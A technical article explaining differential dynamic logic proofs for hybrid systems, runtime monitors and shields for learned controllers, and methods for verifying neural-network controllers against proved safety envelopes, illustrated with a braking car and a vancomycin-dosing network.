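Since z isn't part of the car, we can choose its starting value so that vz² = 1. The product stays at 1, which is impossible if v is zero or negative, so v > 0 throughout. We can now drop z from the proof.

The new equation must be linear in the ghost. If it were z′ = z² with z starting at 1, z would become infinite after one second. The enlarged system could not run longer than that, so a proof about it would cover only the car's first second.

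Platzer and Tan turn the same technique into a general rule that e ≥ 0 is an invariant if e′ ≥ g·e for some polynomial g. They apply it to a nonlinear system whose state (u, v) spirals towards the unit circle. For e = 1 − u² − v², the derivative is −½(u² + v²)e, so the rule applies with g = −½(u² + v²). This proves, with one differentiation, that a state that starts inside the circle never crosses it.

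### One proof for every permitted acceleration

The controller proved safe so far has only two options. In the more permissive envelope described earlier, the controller is:

```
ctrl  ≡  (?G; a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A))  ∪  (a := −B)
```

By the "any value" axiom, the proof must now work for all a, and the test adds the assumption −B ≤ a ≤ A. The braking branch is the same as before. In the other branch v′ = a, where a is an unknown number, and the derivative of M becomes

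> 2(A − a)(v + (A + B)(T − t))

Both factors are at least 0, because a ≤ A, v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T. So M ≥ 0 is still an invariant, and the rest of the proof carries over unchanged. (The lower limit on a isn't needed. It is there because the brakes can't do more, and harder braking would be safe.)

The proof uses nothing about a except that it is at most A. The acceleration could come from a human driver, a lookup table or a neural network with millions of weights, and it need not follow any pattern from one decision to the next. The network's size doesn't affect how hard the proof is. But the proof doesn't show that a particular network stays within the limits, so somebody has to establish that separately.

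Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, use the same pattern for controllers in general. At each sampling instant, their controller may pick any input u that satisfies a formula E(x, u), called the envelope, where x is the state. They prove in dL that the system stays safe for unlimited time if it passes two checks over a single sampling period. The state must stay safe throughout the period, and at least one input must satisfy the envelope at the end of it, so that the controller always has an input to choose.

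### What dL can prove

These proofs rely on the rules being *sound*, meaning that they prove only true formulas. Logicians can check each rule once, however long the proofs that use it. Using dL to rederive published results has also exposed errors. Platzer mentions mistakes in earlier methods for proving that a system eventually reaches a goal, and in published Lyapunov functions, which are supposed to show that a system settles down.

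The converse is *completeness*, meaning that the rules can prove every true formula. No workable set of rules for dL can be complete in this sense. Hybrid programs can define the whole numbers by repeating x := x + 1, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. It still applies without loops and assignments, because the equations s′ = c, c′ = −s make s oscillate, and the evenly spaced times at which s is 0 can represent the whole numbers.

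dL does have *relative* completeness. In *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* (2008), Platzer proved that every valid dL formula can be derived by the rules from valid formulas about differential equations. Choices, tests and loops therefore need no further rules, and anyone who could answer every question about differential equations could do the same for hybrid systems.

Platzer (2012), in *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems*, added a matching theorem for purely discrete programs. It replaces each differential equation x′ = f(x) with many small jumps x := x + h·f(x), where h is the step size. These jumps are inaccurate. Under the rotation above, a point in the unit disk stays there forever, but each jump multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h², so every approximation that starts on the edge leaves the disk, however small h is. The new axiom handles these errors by requiring a safety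 tolerance for each time limit, and then a step size small enough to stay within that tolerance. As stated, this works for regions that don't include their boundary, and regions like the disk need further arguments. Platzer sums up the two theorems as "hybrid = continuous = discrete". Neither theorem gives an algorithm that decides every formula, because no algorithm can answer every question about purely continuous or purely discrete systems.

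For invariants of differential equations, a stronger result holds that doesn't depend on an unavailable source of answers. *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (Platzer and Tan, 2018) showed that dL can prove every true invariant of polynomial differential equations when the invariant and the evolution domain are formulas of real arithmetic. dL can also disprove false ones, so an algorithm can decide whether a proposed condition is an invariant. Differential invariants, cuts and ghosts are enough for conditions built from equations. Inequalities need additional axioms, including ones stating that solutions exist and are unique.

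The 2020 journal version extends the theorem to functions such as exponentials and sines. It still reduces the question to arithmetic, but arithmetic with sines is undecidable, so there is no longer an algorithm that always gives an answer.

The theorem applies only after someone has proposed a condition. Given d ≥ 0 for the braking car, the algorithm would reject it but wouldn't find v² ≤ 2Bd as a replacement. Platzer and Tan describe finding concise invariants as the remaining practical challenge.

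Deciding can also be slow. *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) reports that the general procedure may need a number of successive derivatives that is doubly exponential in the number of variables. It shows that for linear equations and linear conditions, the number of derivatives never has to exceed the number of variables. It also proves completeness for safety questions about linear equations when there is a time limit, the set of starting states is bounded and includes its boundary, and the safe region excludes its boundary. These proofs need only linear arithmetic, which is much easier to decide.

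### The need for experts

The main objection to the deductive approach is that proofs take skilled people a long time. Even the short car proof requires someone to find J and M. Kabra and colleagues call the need for expert effort the approach's one big disadvantage. In one of their five case studies, a nuclear plant's coolant system must absorb enough heat by a deadline without discharging too much coolant. They report that an expert needed three days to prove by hand that it does.

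Another of their cases shows what the expert contributes. A forest department must keep populations of predators and prey above minimum levels forever, but it can add animals only at unpredictable intervals of any length. The solution is to add animals until both populations reach the one pair of sizes at which neither changes, so the length of the wait no longer matters. The proof needs a seldom-used rule for equations and a loop invariant with ten conditions. The complete script is 49 lines long.

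The language model GPT-5 wrote that script. Kabra and colleagues had it propose a proof, ran the proof in KeYmaera X (the successor to KeYmaera), and had GPT-5 summarise what went wrong before trying again. This method proved all five cases, each within eight runs and a budget of 24 dollars. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of them. When GPT-5 received the full list of earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. GPT-5's mistakes slow the search but don't make the result unsound, since KeYmaera X accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules.

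Five cases are a small sample, but they were chosen to be hard, and the result considerably weakens the objection as it applies to finding proofs. People had also used the method with human guidance on more than textbook examples long before. Platzer's 2008 paper included a case study of the European Train Control System with symbolic parameters. Platzer even counts guidance as an advantage, because designers often know a system's critical invariant and can supply it when automatic search fails.

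Even when proofs are automated, someone still has to write the right model. Platzer's survey includes a model of a car much like the one here, at position x and approaching a stoplight at position m. The printed condition for accelerating has x − m where it should have the distance m − x. Before the light, x − m is negative, so the car in the printed model can never accelerate there. The safety formula is still valid, and a prover would accept it.

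## Checking a learned controller while it runs

A small program can keep a network inside a proved envelope by testing each action just before it reaches the engine or the brakes. If an action fails the test, the program sends a proved one instead. Nobody has to understand the network or bound its outputs, and the network can change while it runs, so the method also suits controllers that are still learning.

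*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) tests whether the proved model could have taken the same step as the real system. As long as it could, the real system is following a run of the model, and the safety proof covers all such runs. A program that tested the safety condition d ≥ 0 instead would react only after the crash. Testing the invariant d ≥ v²/(2B) would also be too late, since a car that violates it can no longer stop in time.

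### From an observed step to a formula

Let d, v, a and t be the values before a step and d⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ the values after it. The statement "the model α can make this step" is a diamond formula:

> ⟨α⟩ (d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

It is true exactly when some run of α leads from the old values to the new ones. A car's computer can't evaluate it many times a second, because α contains a loop, free choices and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore simplifies the formula in advance, using the axioms of dL, until only arithmetic over old and new values remains. The diamond axioms resemble the box axioms, with "and" in place of "implies" for tests and "or" in place of "and" for choices:

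```
any value    ⟨x := *⟩ P      ↔   ∃x P
test         ⟨?F⟩ P          ↔   F ∧ P
sequence     ⟨α; β⟩ P        ↔   ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩ P
choice       ⟨α ∪ β⟩ P       ↔   ⟨α⟩ P ∨ ⟨β⟩ P
```

Two further simplifications each replace a formula with a stronger one. The first runs the loop only once. The second, used when checking only the controller, runs the differential equation for zero seconds, which is possible wherever its evolution domain holds. Because the formulas are stronger, the finished test never accepts a step that the model forbids, though it may reject some that are allowed.

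A stuck proof is useful here, although it would normally be a failure, because the conditions that the prover cannot establish in advance are the ones the program has to check at runtime.

### The car's controller monitor

A *controller monitor* tests only the control decision. In the permissive envelope, the controller changes nothing but a, and the plant can start whenever v ≥ 0. The formula to simplify is

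> ⟨(?G; a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)) ∪ (a := −B)⟩ (a = a⁺ ∧ v ≥ 0)

The axioms turn this into

> (G ∧ ∃a (−B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ v ≥ 0)) ∨ (−B = a⁺ ∧ v ≥ 0)

Since a has to equal a⁺, we can substitute a⁺ for it and drop the quantifier:

> v ≥ 0 ∧ ((G ∧ −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A) ∨ a⁺ = −B)

With A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, G requires 54.35 metres at 20 m/s. If the network proposes accelerating at 1.3 m/s², the proposal passes at 60 metres but fails at 50 metres, where the program brakes at 5 m/s² instead.

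Mitsch and Platzer warn against reading such a test off the program by eye, even though it looks easy. In their water tank example, the model contains t := 0, so a reader might conclude that t⁺ must be 0, but time passes after the reset. Evaluating the finished test takes time proportional to the test's length, regardless of the network's size.

Their theorem about controller monitors has three main conditions. The model must have a safety proof that uses an invariant, the current state must satisfy that invariant, and the controller may change only its own outputs. If these conditions hold and an action passes the monitor, the envelope permits the action, the invariant still holds afterwards, and the modelled plant can continue from there. The theorem doesn't cover a car that is already too close, and it doesn't establish that the real car moves as the model predicts.

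### Checking the plant

A *model monitor* applies the same method to a whole round of control and motion. For the car, it adds these conditions to the controller monitor:

> v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺,  d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − a⁺(t⁺)²/2,  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T,  v⁺ ≥ 0

Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the first state satisfies the initial conditions and every consecutive pair of observations passes, then every observed state is safe.

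Exact equations are too strict for real sensors. If a car starts 60 metres away at 20 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s², it should be 49.75 metres away after half a second, and a reading of 49.7 would raise an alarm. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) checks only the facts about motion that the safety proof used. For the car, that could be the invariant M ≥ 0 from the proof about acceleration. After half a second it requires d⁺ ≥ (v⁺)²/(2B), or at least 44.1 metres at the new speed of 21 m/s, so a reading of 49.7 passes and one of 43 fails.

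Both versions detect a departure from the model only after it has happened, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at 3 m/s² instead of the modelled 5. At 20 m/s and 45 metres from the obstacle, the controller monitor permits only full braking, which would be enough on a dry road. Half a second later the speed is 18.5 m/s when it should be 17.5, so the exact monitor detects the departure at its first check. The relaxed monitor needs another half second. Stopping on this road takes 66.7 metres from the moment braking starts, so both detections come too late and the car hits the obstacle at 11.4 m/s.

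Mitsch and Platzer offer a third test for this problem, the *prediction monitor*. Before an action takes effect, it checks that the invariant will hold until the next control decision under every deviation up to a fixed bound. The bound is necessary because nothing can be guaranteed about a plant that may behave arbitrarily. If the bound covers the wet road, the controller must keep a distance of 66.7 metres at 20 m/s in all weather.

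### From the formula to machine code

A proof about a monitor formula doesn't cover the program that evaluates it. VeriPhy generates that program and extends the proof to it. The program, called a sandbox, repeats a short cycle:

1. Ask the untrusted controller for an action.
2. If the controller monitor accepts the action, carry it out. Otherwise carry out the fallback action.
3. Read the sensors and check the plant.
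4. If the check passes, start again. If it fails, leave the loop and report a violation.

Bohrer and colleagues proved that the sandbox is safe if the original model is safe and the monitors and fallback are correct. VeriPhy then replaces real numbers with intervals of 32-bit integers. A comparison between intervals can be true, false or unknown, and the sandbox treats "unknown" as a failed check. Rounding can therefore cause unnecessary interventions but cannot let a bad action through. A compiler with its own correctness proof translates the result into machine code.

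The sandbox was tested on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control cycle of about 0.2 seconds. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. The sandbox's envelope lets the robot drive at any speed up to the maximum if it cannot reach the obstacle before the next decision, and otherwise makes it stop. One of the two test controllers deliberately sped up to the maximum near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. Both controllers followed simple hand-written rules, but the sandbox would treat a neural network the same way, because it checks only the value the controller proposes.

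The guarantee ends when the plant check fails. Control then passes to recovery code that nobody has verified.

### Shielding a controller during training

In *reinforcement learning*, a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Without protection, it may crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. A monitor that runs during training as well as afterwards prevents these crashes, and is called a *shield* when used this way.

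In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer introduced a dL version called Justified Speculative Control. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020), the verified model lists the learner's actions and the condition under which each is safe. A controller monitor limits the learner to the safe actions, while a model monitor checks for differences between the model and reality. If the model turns out to be wrong, the learner may speculate by trying actions the proof doesn't justify, and safety isn't guaranteed while it does so.

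*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses that gap by starting with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The learner may take only actions that are safe under all of them. After each step, the algorithm discards every candidate whose model monitor fails. For the car, one candidate might have B = 5 for a dry road and another B = 3 for a wet one. At first the car must keep the longer distance required by B = 3. Braking fully for half a second from 20 m/s then slows it to 17.5 or 18.5 m/s, which rules out one candidate. A variant of the algorithm looks for safe actions that distinguish the candidates in this way.

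The safety theorem requires the true model to be among the candidate models. In the main experiment, a simulated cruise control had to avoid the car in front while an unknown factor distorted its acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes and collected considerably more reward than Justified Speculative Control, which had 204 crashes. The comparison favours the new method because its candidate models included the unknown factor, but it does show that relying on a single wrong model can lead to crashes. The monitors in this experiment were translated into Python by hand, so the proofs did not extend to the code.

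### Camera images

These methods need numbers such as d and v, which early experiments took from the simulator. Hunt and colleagues trained an object detector to find the safety-relevant objects in an image and passed their positions to the monitor. The learner still received the whole image, so it could pursue rewards that depended on things the detector did not detect. When the monitor rejected an action, the program picked one of the safe actions at random.

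They built this method on PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the two. The table gives medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward, shielded | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects on a grid | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
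| Cleaning up among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the learner earns reward for removing them. The reward therefore encourages collisions, but the shield prevents them because it doesn't depend on the reward.

The theorem behind the zeros assumes that the detector never misplaces an object by more than a known distance. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which seems fair for these simple two-dimensional graphics, where they trained the detector on artificial scenes made from one picture of each object. The assumption is strong for a camera on a road, where a detector may miss a pedestrian. Hunt and colleagues recommend studying how well the detectors withstand images designed to fool them.

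### Shields that loosen with experience

A finite list of candidates works for a road that is either wet or dry, but a braking rate can take any value in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes bounds on unknown quantities in the envelope. For the car, b is a lower bound on the true braking rate and replaces B in the condition for accelerating. One proof covers every b no greater than the true rate, so the shield can raise b without a new proof as measurements arrive.

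Suppose the designer knows only that the brakes achieve at least 3 m/s². With b = 3, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 83.75 metres before it may accelerate. The car then measures its braking rate, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the new bound is wrong. A single reading of 4.9 supports only b = 2.5, which is worse than the bound the designer already had. Twenty-five independent readings with an average of 4.9 give b = 4.4, which reduces the distance to about 60 metres.

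The statistics are valid only if the learner cannot choose readings based on their values. The shield therefore hides the values while the learner decides which readings to combine, and it doesn't reuse a reading in a later control cycle. Each new estimate uses up part of a fixed budget for the total probability of error, and the learner can be trained to allocate this budget well. If the environment fits the parametric model, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of at least one minus the budget.

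Feng and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with an unshielded learner and with a fixed shield in the style of Justified Speculative Control. The simulated tasks were a train carrying goods over a hill, a train on unfamiliar tracks, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding an intruder. The returns below are average rewards per episode after training, over three runs.

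| Task | Return, unshielded | Return, adaptive | Return, fixed | Training crashes, unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill train | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Track train, smooth slopes or noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Track train, irregular slopes or precise sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, as the theorem predicts for simulators that match the model, so the returns are more informative. The fixed shield reduced returns in every setting, and it made success impossible in the bridge task because it never used what the robot learned about the bridge's position. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the lost return on the hill and most or all of it in the other settings. Unshielded learners kept crashing after training in four of the five settings, with 25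 crashes in 10,000 steps for the aircraft. Shielding increased training time by 2% to 15%.

Some of the cost comes from the envelope and has nothing to do with uncertainty. At 20 m/s and 48 metres, the car's monitor accepts only full braking. But braking at 3 m/s² until the next decision would also be safe, since it leaves 38.4 metres when the car needs 34.2. A less restrictive test would use the proposed acceleration a⁺ where G uses the maximum A:

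> d ≥ vT + a⁺T²/2 + (v + a⁺T)²/(2B)

Feng and colleagues give a test of this form in an introductory example about a train, but it is wrong for a vehicle that stops before the next decision. The formula treats the vehicle as if it rolled backwards after stopping. With v = 1 m/s, a⁺ = −1 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 2 s, the right-hand side is 0.1 metres, but the vehicle rolls 0.5 metres before it stops. The example isn't one of their four case studies, and their framework requires a proof that each round preserves the invariant, which would expose the error. More permissive envelopes tend to need extra cases, like the one for stopping early here, and so take more work to prove.

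### The fallback action

All of these methods need a safe action to substitute. For the car, full braking works because the envelope permits it in every state. In general, somebody must prove that the invariant implies ⟨ctrl⟩ true, meaning that the controller has at least one permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. Feng and colleagues show that a program can then compute such an action in any of these states, although the designer usually supplies one explicitly because that is faster.

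Finding a safe action is harder with several candidate models, because the action has to be safe under all of them. If one model has a stationary obstacle ahead and another has a truck close behind that cannot stop, driving on may be unsafe under the first and braking unsafe under the second. Fulton and Platzer assume that such conflicts don't arise.

Many systems also can't make themselves safe by stopping. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre that stays safe for as long as the danger lasts. Finding such a manoeuvre may be most of the work of designing the envelope, and improving the network doesn't make it easier.

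## Verifying a neural network against a proved envelope before deployment

A runtime monitor checks each action while the car is moving. The alternative is to check the network in advance on every input it could receive, then let it drive without a runtime monitor. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, does this advance check by reusing two formulas from the methods described so far, the loop invariant and the controller monitor.

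### Searching for one bad input

VerSAILLE has four steps:

1. Start from a *contract*, which is a proved formula of the form init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.
2. Take the invariant J from its proof, and use ModelPlex to compute the controller monitor for ctrl.
3. Ask a network verifier for an input that satisfies J and for which the network's output violates the monitor.
4. If no such input exists, replace ctrl with the network. The closed loop is then safe for unlimited time.

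For the car with A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, J is v ≥ 0 and v² ≤ 10d, and the condition G for accelerating is 10d ≥ v² + 1.4v + 0.14. Suppose the network only chooses between accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s². Braking always passes the monitor, so the verifier has to look for a state in which

> v ≥ 0,  v² ≤ 10d < v² + 1.4v + 0.14,  and the network accelerates

At 20 m/s these are the distances from 40 up to 42.814 metres.

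The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two ReLU units and computes the score

> s = d − 0.014 − 1.14v − 2·max(0, v − 10) − 2·max(0, v − 20)

The network accelerates if s ≥ 0 and brakes otherwise. This means it accelerates when d is at least a threshold that depends on speed and has three straight pieces. At 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s, this threshold equals the exact one from G, which is 0.014, 11.414, 42.814 and 94.214 metres respectively. The exact threshold curves upwards, so straight lines between points on it never fall below it. The search therefore finds no counterexample up to 30 m/s, and the network is safe in that range.

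Above 30 m/s the last straight piece is too low. At 40 m/s and 162 metres the network accelerates, although G requires 165.614 metres. Trained networks have the same problem outside the range of their training data, so VerSAILLE lets the user limit the search to a range such as v ≤ 30. Teuber and colleagues prove that the contract stays valid if the plant ends with a test for that range. But the test removes every run that leaves the range, so the proof doesn't cover a car that speeds up past 30 m/s. This is harmless if the car physically cannot go faster, but otherwise something else has to enforce the limit.

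A network that outputs the acceleration as a number has a different problem, because between 40 and 42.814 metres the monitor accepts only −5, and a trained network will hardly ever output exactly −5. Clipping the output to the range from −5 to 2 helps, because any output below −5 then becomes −5, which is full braking. ReLU units can do the clipping, so the verifier can treat it as part of the network.

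### The network as a hybrid program

The conclusion of step 4 has to be a dL formula, but hybrid programs have no statement for running a network. VerSAILLE therefore defines a program that behaves exactly like the network, called its *nondeterministic mirror*. For the car it is

```
mirror  ≡  a⁺ := *; ?κ(d, v, a⁺); a := a⁺
```

Here κ is an arithmetic formula that is true exactly when a⁺ is the network's output for d and v. The program assigns an arbitrary number to a⁺, discards the run if κ is false, and otherwise uses a⁺ as the acceleration. Each ReLU unit y = max(0, z) contributes (z ≥ 0 ∧ y = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ y = 0) to κ, and the intermediate values are existentially quantified.

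The test cannot make the program safe by removing all its runs, since a network has an output for every input.

The mirror gives the sentence "the car is safe with this network" an exact meaning in dL. Nobody has to prove properties of it statement by statement, which would be infeasible for a network of realistic size. Mirrors exist for nearly all common networks, including those with sigmoid units, which are handled with the same differential equation that Verisig uses. Mirrors assume exact real arithmetic, but *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) deals with the rounding errors of real hardware.

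### Why the proof carries over

The argument relies on *refinement*. A program α refines a program β, written α ≤ β, if β can reach every state that α can reach from the current state. If α ≤ β and [β]φ is true, then [α]φ is also true, because φ holds in every state β can reach.

*Differential refinement logic* (dRL) adds formulas of the form α ≤ β to dL. In *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, Prebet and Platzer (2024) use the example of a car. If engineers prove that the time-triggered model of the car refines an event-triggered one, they can verify the event-triggered model, which is easier, and build the time-triggered one, which is realistic. They also added the core of the logic to KeYmaera X, which took four hours and about 300 lines of code. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses dRL to reorganise models and prove that each change is a refinement.

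Refinement preserves box formulas but not diamond formulas. A network that always brakes refines the car's envelope, and it never gets anywhere.

Since α ≤ β is itself a formula, it can have conditions. VerSAILLE needs only J → mirror ≤ ctrl, so the network may do anything at all in states outside J. This looks circular at first. The verifier checks only inputs that satisfy J, but the car stays in J only if the network behaves well. Induction over the rounds of the loop removes the circularity:

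- The car starts in J, because the contract's proof shows that init implies J.
- Suppose the car is in J after n rounds. The verifier found no violation in J, so the network's next action passes the monitor. ModelPlex guarantees that ctrl could then have chosen the same action.
- The plant moves as it would have moved after ctrl, so J holds again after round n + 1, by the contract's own proof.
- J implies safety, so the car is safe after every round.

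Teuber and colleagues prove a general soundness theorem. Suppose a contract has the invariant J and a correct controller monitor. If a sound verifier, meaning one that never overlooks a violation, finds no input that satisfies J while the output violates the monitor, then init → [(mirror; plant)*] safe is valid.

Real networks often output something other than an acceleration. In the highway case study of Prebet and colleagues, the network outputs three scores, and the largest determines whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. They wrote a second controller that sets the three scores arbitrarily, derives the acceleration from them and then applies the envelope's checks. They proved in KeYmaera X that this controller refines the original one when the scores are ignored, so the safety proof carried over with little extra work.

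The proof still assumes that the surrounding software translates the scores correctly, which the simulator's default configuration did not do. Its "brake" action lowered a reference speed by one step, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that reference. A car driving at 10 m/s with a reference speed of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues had to train a new network with a different configuration before the specification applied.

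### Queries that ordinary verifiers reject

Most network verifiers require the user to specify a set of inputs and a list of forbidden output sets, each described by linear inequalities. The verifier then searches for an input in the given set whose output lies in a forbidden set.

The car's question doesn't fit because it contains v². Replacing the curve v² = 10d with straight lines puts some states on the wrong side. If the lines cut off part of J, the search misses states near J's edge, where a wrong action is most dangerous. If the lines add states to J, the search reports violations in states from which the car could not have stopped.

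The logical structure of a monitor is another obstacle. A monitor nests "and" and "or" and mixes conditions on inputs with conditions on outputs. The largest queries in the aircraft study by Teuber and colleagues contain up to 112 different basic inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep. To use an ordinary verifier, one has to split such a formula into pieces of the form it accepts, and there may be an enormous number of them.

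### How Mosaic answers them

The *Mosaic* algorithm turns one of these queries into many ordinary ones and then corrects for the approximation. Teuber and colleagues implemented it for ReLU networks in a tool called N³V, or NCubeV.

To see it work, suppose that training had left the small network with a slightly wrong weight, 1.7 in place of the first 2:

> s = d − 0.014 − 1.14v − 1.7·max(0, v − 10) − 2·max(0, v − 20)

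**Linearize.** Mosaic encloses each nonlinear term between linear ones. For speeds from 10 to 20 m/s, v² lies between 30v − 225 and 30v − 200. Any violation in this range must therefore satisfy

> 30v − 225 ≤ 10d < 31.4v − 199.86

The original inequalities stay in the query next to these new ones, because a later step needs them.

Mosaic then divides the input space into regions that don't overlap, and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region into one query. In the example, the regions could be speeds from 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30 m/s. An ordinary verifier can answer each query. Computing what a network does on a region takes the most computation, and grouping the outputs by region means the verifier does it only once per region.

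Between 10 and 20 m/s, the first ReLU unit is on and the second is off, so the network is a single linear function, s = d + 16.986 − 2.84v. In the enumeration step, the verifier reports this function and the region on which it holds. One violation of the linear query is v = 11 m/s and d = 14.3 metres, where s is 0.046 and the network accelerates. But G requires only 13.654 metres at this speed, so accelerating is allowed. This is a false alarm caused by the approximation of v².

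**Filter.** In the last step, Mosaic returns to the original inequalities and puts the linear function in place of the network. It asks whether some v between 10 and 20 and some d satisfy

> v² ≤ 10d < v² + 1.4v + 0.14  and  d ≥ 2.84v − 16.986

An SMT solver, which determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, can answer this exactly. This case is also simple enough to solve by hand. Eliminating d leaves (v − 10)(v − 17) > 0, so in this region the network is unsafe only above 17 m/s. For example, at 20 m/s and 41 metres, the network makes the car accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the car is 38.99 metres away, moving at 20.2 m/s, and needs 40.8 metres to stop.

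The final question has two unknowns because the network has two inputs, and it would still have two if the network had a thousand units. This makes the exact check computationally feasible.

Teuber and colleagues proved that Mosaic is sound and complete. For any piecewise linear network, any formula of polynomial arithmetic and any bounded ranges for the variables, it terminates and answers "unsafe" if and only if a real violation exists. Without the filter, one of the aircraft networks would have failed because of approximation alone, although it was safe in the scenario studied.

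The number of queries shows how much work the partition saves. The table compares how many combinations of linear conditions the logical structure allows, how many of those are also arithmetically possible, and how many queries Mosaic passes to the verifier.

| Case | Allowed by logic | Allowed by arithmetic | Mosaic queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Aircraft, previous advice to descend at 2,500 ft/min or more | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

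The drop from 39 trillion to 19,000 overstates the improvement, because the larger number is an upper bound on what a tool would generate if it expanded the formula without checking the arithmetic. Nearly all of those combinations are impossible, such as v > 20 together with v < 10. Grouping by region reduces the number of possible combinations by a factor of about 3.5. The main improvement is discarding the impossible combinations without listing them first.

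### How large a network can be

For a query with M basic inequalities and a network with N ReLU units and I inputs, the worst-case running time of Mosaic grows like

> 2^(M + N + 2^I)

Running an exact procedure for real arithmetic on the entire network would take time that grows like 2^(M + 2^(N + I)). For a network with 2 inputs and 128 units, the exponent is M + 2¹³⁰, compared with M + 132 when each pattern of on and off units is handled separately. The second approach still takes time exponential in the size of the network, but in practice most of these patterns never occur on the inputs in question.

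Teuber and colleagues tested N³V on cruise control, with two inputs and networks of 128 and 256 units. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. They also ran six general-purpose solvers on the problem for the larger network. Two returned "unknown", three ran for 12 hours without a result, and one ran out of memory. A finer approximation of the nonlinear terms rules out more false alarms but creates more queries, and for one network it raised N³V's time from 87 to 300 seconds.

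Teuber and colleagues' largest network had 270 units, in six layers of 45. Some verification tools handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but they do so when checking small changes to a single input, such as noise in one image. An envelope has to hold on the entire invariant, and Teuber and colleagues report that other work on such global properties had reached about 100 units.

In a later application, Prebet and colleagues made their second highway network smaller, with two layers of 16 units, because the computation required grows exponentially with network size. Analysing their full specification, which covered up to five cars, still took 1.9 hours. Better verifiers may allow larger networks, since Mosaic can use any complete verifier for linear queries on piecewise linear networks. Being able to use such verifiers is also a reason to analyse the network separately from the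 physics. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which develops a faster method for analysing network and plant together, describes the existing joint methods as giving up scalability, a barrier that doesn't affect verifiers for networks alone.

### The same split for an antibiotic

The idea doesn't depend on dL. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections, and too high a concentration in the blood can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified a network that chooses a dose every 12 hours from the patient's current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They aimed to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however long the treatment lasts.

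One study proved the part about the body in Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant formerly called Coq, and checked the network with the verifier Marabou. The problem was described once, in the specification language Vehicle, and translated for both tools.

In their model, the concentration due to a single dose rises while the body absorbs the drug, reaches a peak and then decays. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose. A sufficient condition on the network is therefore

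> c + k · dose ≤ limit

where c is the current concentration and k is the peak caused by one unit of the drug. Take an absorption rate of 1 per hour, an elimination rate of 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 litres, which are made-up values. The peak then comes after 2.6 hours, and k is 0.0155 mg/L for each milligram. With a limit of 40 mg/L and a current concentration of 20 mg/L, the network may give up to about 1,290 mg.

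The Rocq proof is by induction over doses. It assumes that the time between doses is at least the time to the peak. The contributions of all earlier doses are therefore already falling when the network chooses a new dose, and the condition ensures that the new dose cannot push the total over the limit. The property that the concentration is at most the limit has the same role here as J has for the car.

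For given patient constants, the condition is linear in c and the dose, so Marabou can check it directly, without Mosaic. The linearity comes from the drug model. A car's stopping distance, by contrast, grows with the square of its speed, so no linear condition captures it exactly. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and the check covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg.

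Marabou checks a condition by searching for a violation. Violating "at most" means satisfying a strict inequality, which Marabou couldn't handle, so Sirman and colleagues had to require "less than" instead. That requirement is impossible to satisfy at the limit itself, so they checked it only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they required a dose so small that they count it as zero.

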